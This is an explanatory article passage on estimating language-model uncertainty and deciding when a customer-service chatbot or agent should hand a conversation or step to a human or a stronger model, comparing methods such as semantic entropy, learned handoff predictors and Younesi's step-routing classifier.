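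*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to represent uncertainty in these weights. Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes the adapter normally and then applies the Laplace approximation to it. BLoB learns a distribution over the adapter's weights during fine-tuning. An ensemble uses several adapters trained for one shared model, which needs far less memory than several full copies of the model.

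An engineer can also train an adapter with dropout and leave the dropout on in use. The masks then at least follow the same distribution as in training, unlike with dropout forced onto the whole model. However, the spread in the outputs reflects only uncertainty about what the adapter learned. If the fixed part of the model contains a wrong fact, every version of the adapter starts from the same mistake.

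### How the methods compare

Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The 16 do not include the Bayesian adapters or Monte Carlo dropout, although Monte Carlo dropout appears in their survey. The table shows the AUROC of six methods for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | Replies needed | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
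| Probability of the whole reply | 1 | 67.6% | 47.3% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 1 | 71.0% | 38.7% |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 69.9% | 45.9% |
| Average similarity between replies | Several | 69.9% | 45.7% |
| Stated probability | 1 | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Probability that its own reply is true | 1 | 65.0% | 37.5% |

On trivia, perplexity from a single reply did slightly better than semantic entropy. On mathematics, most methods did worse than guessing. But judging by the other scores, the model got only about 2% of these problems right, too few to compare the methods reliably.

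Across four small open models, three tasks and seven measures, the two best methods were based on the similarity between replies. The probability of the whole reply came next, although it needs only one reply. The methods that ask the model to assess itself improved by 7% to 10% from the smaller to the larger model in each family. They may therefore work better in the much larger models that companies use, but these tests don't show how much.

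Liu, Pourreza and colleagues found a similar pattern on trivia with Llama-2-7B and ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for an entropy based on token probabilities. Adding noise raised these to 77.2% and 79.9%. Grouping replies by meaning avoids counting different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty, but it didn't beat simpler scores in these tests.

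Escalation also requires a threshold that works for customers' questions, and none of these comparisons used customer-service conversations. As with Vanguard's chatbot, a company should test a score from a single reply before using extra computation on repeated replies.

### Errors that repeat on every run

If a model has wrongly learned that refunds take 30 days instead of 14, it may say 30 on every run, and the semantic entropy is then zero. Liang and colleagues give an example in which all the sampled replies to a mathematics question agree on a wrong answer. The hidden state still showed signs of uncertainty, but the example comes from a model with only half a billion parameters and doesn't show how often a probe would help.

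Drawing more samples doesn't help detect errors that the model repeats on every run. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and 40 of those errors are the same on every run. Even a perfect detector of disagreement between samples would miss these 40, whether it used five samples or 500. If it escalated only the other 60 errors, 940 replies would remain, including the 40 wrong ones, which would have the lowest uncertainty scores.

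Dropout might change some errors that are repeated across ordinary samples, because it alters the network and not just the choice of words. But if the model learned a fact wrongly, the same error can appear with every dropout mask.

Finding such errors requires information from outside the model. A chatbot can compare its reply with the company's refund policy, although this fails if the policy document is out of date. A second model trained on different data may make different mistakes. Random checks by staff would also catch some of these errors.

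### What triggers a handoff

A conversation contains many signs that a customer needs a person, and most can be detected without estimating model uncertainty. In *Time to Transfer*, for example, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) had experts read 7,500 customer-service conversations with a chatbot from Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, and mark each message after which a person should take over. The experts marked a message if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotions, and could also mark it if either side was repeating itself.

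In one conversation, the chatbot told the customer to type "manual" if the problem remained unsolved. A rule like this is easy to build and leaves the choice to the customer, but it takes effect only after the chatbot has failed and the customer has noticed.

A company can also use fixed rules, such as sending complaints about fraud straight to staff however confident the model is, because a mistake would do too much damage. A chatbot that searches company documents before it answers can escalate when the search finds nothing relevant. Intent-based systems, such as those built with Rasa, can also use confidence scores to trigger escalation.

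Neither Vanguard's deployed chatbot nor the commercial system that Zaera and colleagues describe uses Monte Carlo dropout, though two systems are too few to show that no company uses it for live escalation.

### Learning when to hand over

Liu, Gao and colleagues used the Taobao conversations to train a network that predicts, after each message, whether a person should take over. The network bases its prediction on how difficult the message is (judged by length, grammar and rare words), how positive or negative it sounds, and how closely it resembles earlier messages. A close match often means that the customer is repeating a question. The network doesn't estimate the chatbot's uncertainty.

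The experts had marked about 19% of messages. On conversations about clothing, the new network reached an F1 of 67.2%, compared with 61.8% for the best of nine existing methods and 56.0% for BERT. BERT processed each message separately, which put it at a disadvantage. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered the new network's F1 to 63.7%, a larger drop than removing either the difficulty features or the emotion score caused.

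In one conversation, a customer asked several times about a "buy one get one free" offer and received long, general replies. The network flagged the conversation for escalation to a human at the seventh message, and the strongest existing method did so at the tenth. The customer asked for a human at the twelfth.

F1 gives no credit for a handoff one message too early, so Liu, Gao and colleagues designed a score that gives partial credit. In its strictest form, a handoff one message early or late scores 0.61. A setting can penalize late handoffs more than early ones. When it is 0.5, a handoff one message late scores 0.37 and one message early scores 0.72. A company with impatient customers would choose such a value, while one with few staff would choose a value that penalizes early handoffs more.

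However, the score averages only over the handoffs that the network predicts. In the conversation about the offer, a system that ignored the first two marked messages and reacted only when the customer asked for a human would get a perfect score. A company that used this score to compare systems could therefore choose one that hands over too late.

The dataset is also unusual because about 93% of its conversations contain at least one message that requires a person. A chatbot that solves most problems by itself would have far fewer such conversations, so a larger share of the same network's handoffs would be needless.

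### Handing single steps to a stronger model

Newer assistants also carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching a calendar or moving a meeting. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) tested a system that decides at every step whether a small model should act or pass that step to a stronger one. Escalating to a person also requires deciding when to trust the first model.

The small model proposes an action, and a separate classifier then estimates the chance that the action is wrong. The classifier's inputs include token probabilities, agreement between repeated proposals, errors in earlier steps, and whether the action has the required fields. Actions that change something, such as deleting a file, must have a lower estimated risk to proceed than actions that only read information. This follows the logic of cost-based thresholds, since a wrong deletion does more damage than a wrong search.

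Younesi used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 100 scripted tasks that took about four steps on average.

| Method | Steps sent to the stronger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
| Random steps | 30% | 60% |
| One decision per task | 30% | 57% |
| Agreement between repeated proposals | 38% | 66% |
| Younesi's classifier | 30% | 69% |
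| Stronger model only | 100% | 82% |

The classifier did significantly better than the small model alone (p = 0.0003) and than deciding once per task which model to use (p = 0.03). Its lead of nine percentage points over sending random steps to the stronger model was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Neither was its lead of three points over using agreement between proposals to decide (p = 0.63), although that method sent more steps to the stronger model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using the stronger model for nearly a third of the steps, and less from choosing the right steps.

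Choosing which actions to send to the stronger model also helps less as the small model improves. In a separate test of single actions, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 88.5% of the time on its own. Sending up to half of its actions to the stronger model raised this to 90.4% when a classifier chose them and 90.8% when they were chosen at random.

A human backup takes longer and costs more than the stronger model, but may have information that neither model has and can make an exception to the rules. The stronger model answers within seconds and is always available, so a needless handoff to it does little harm, but the two models come from the same family and may share some mistakes. When neither model's action passes a safety check, Younesi's system stops or asks the user for clarification.
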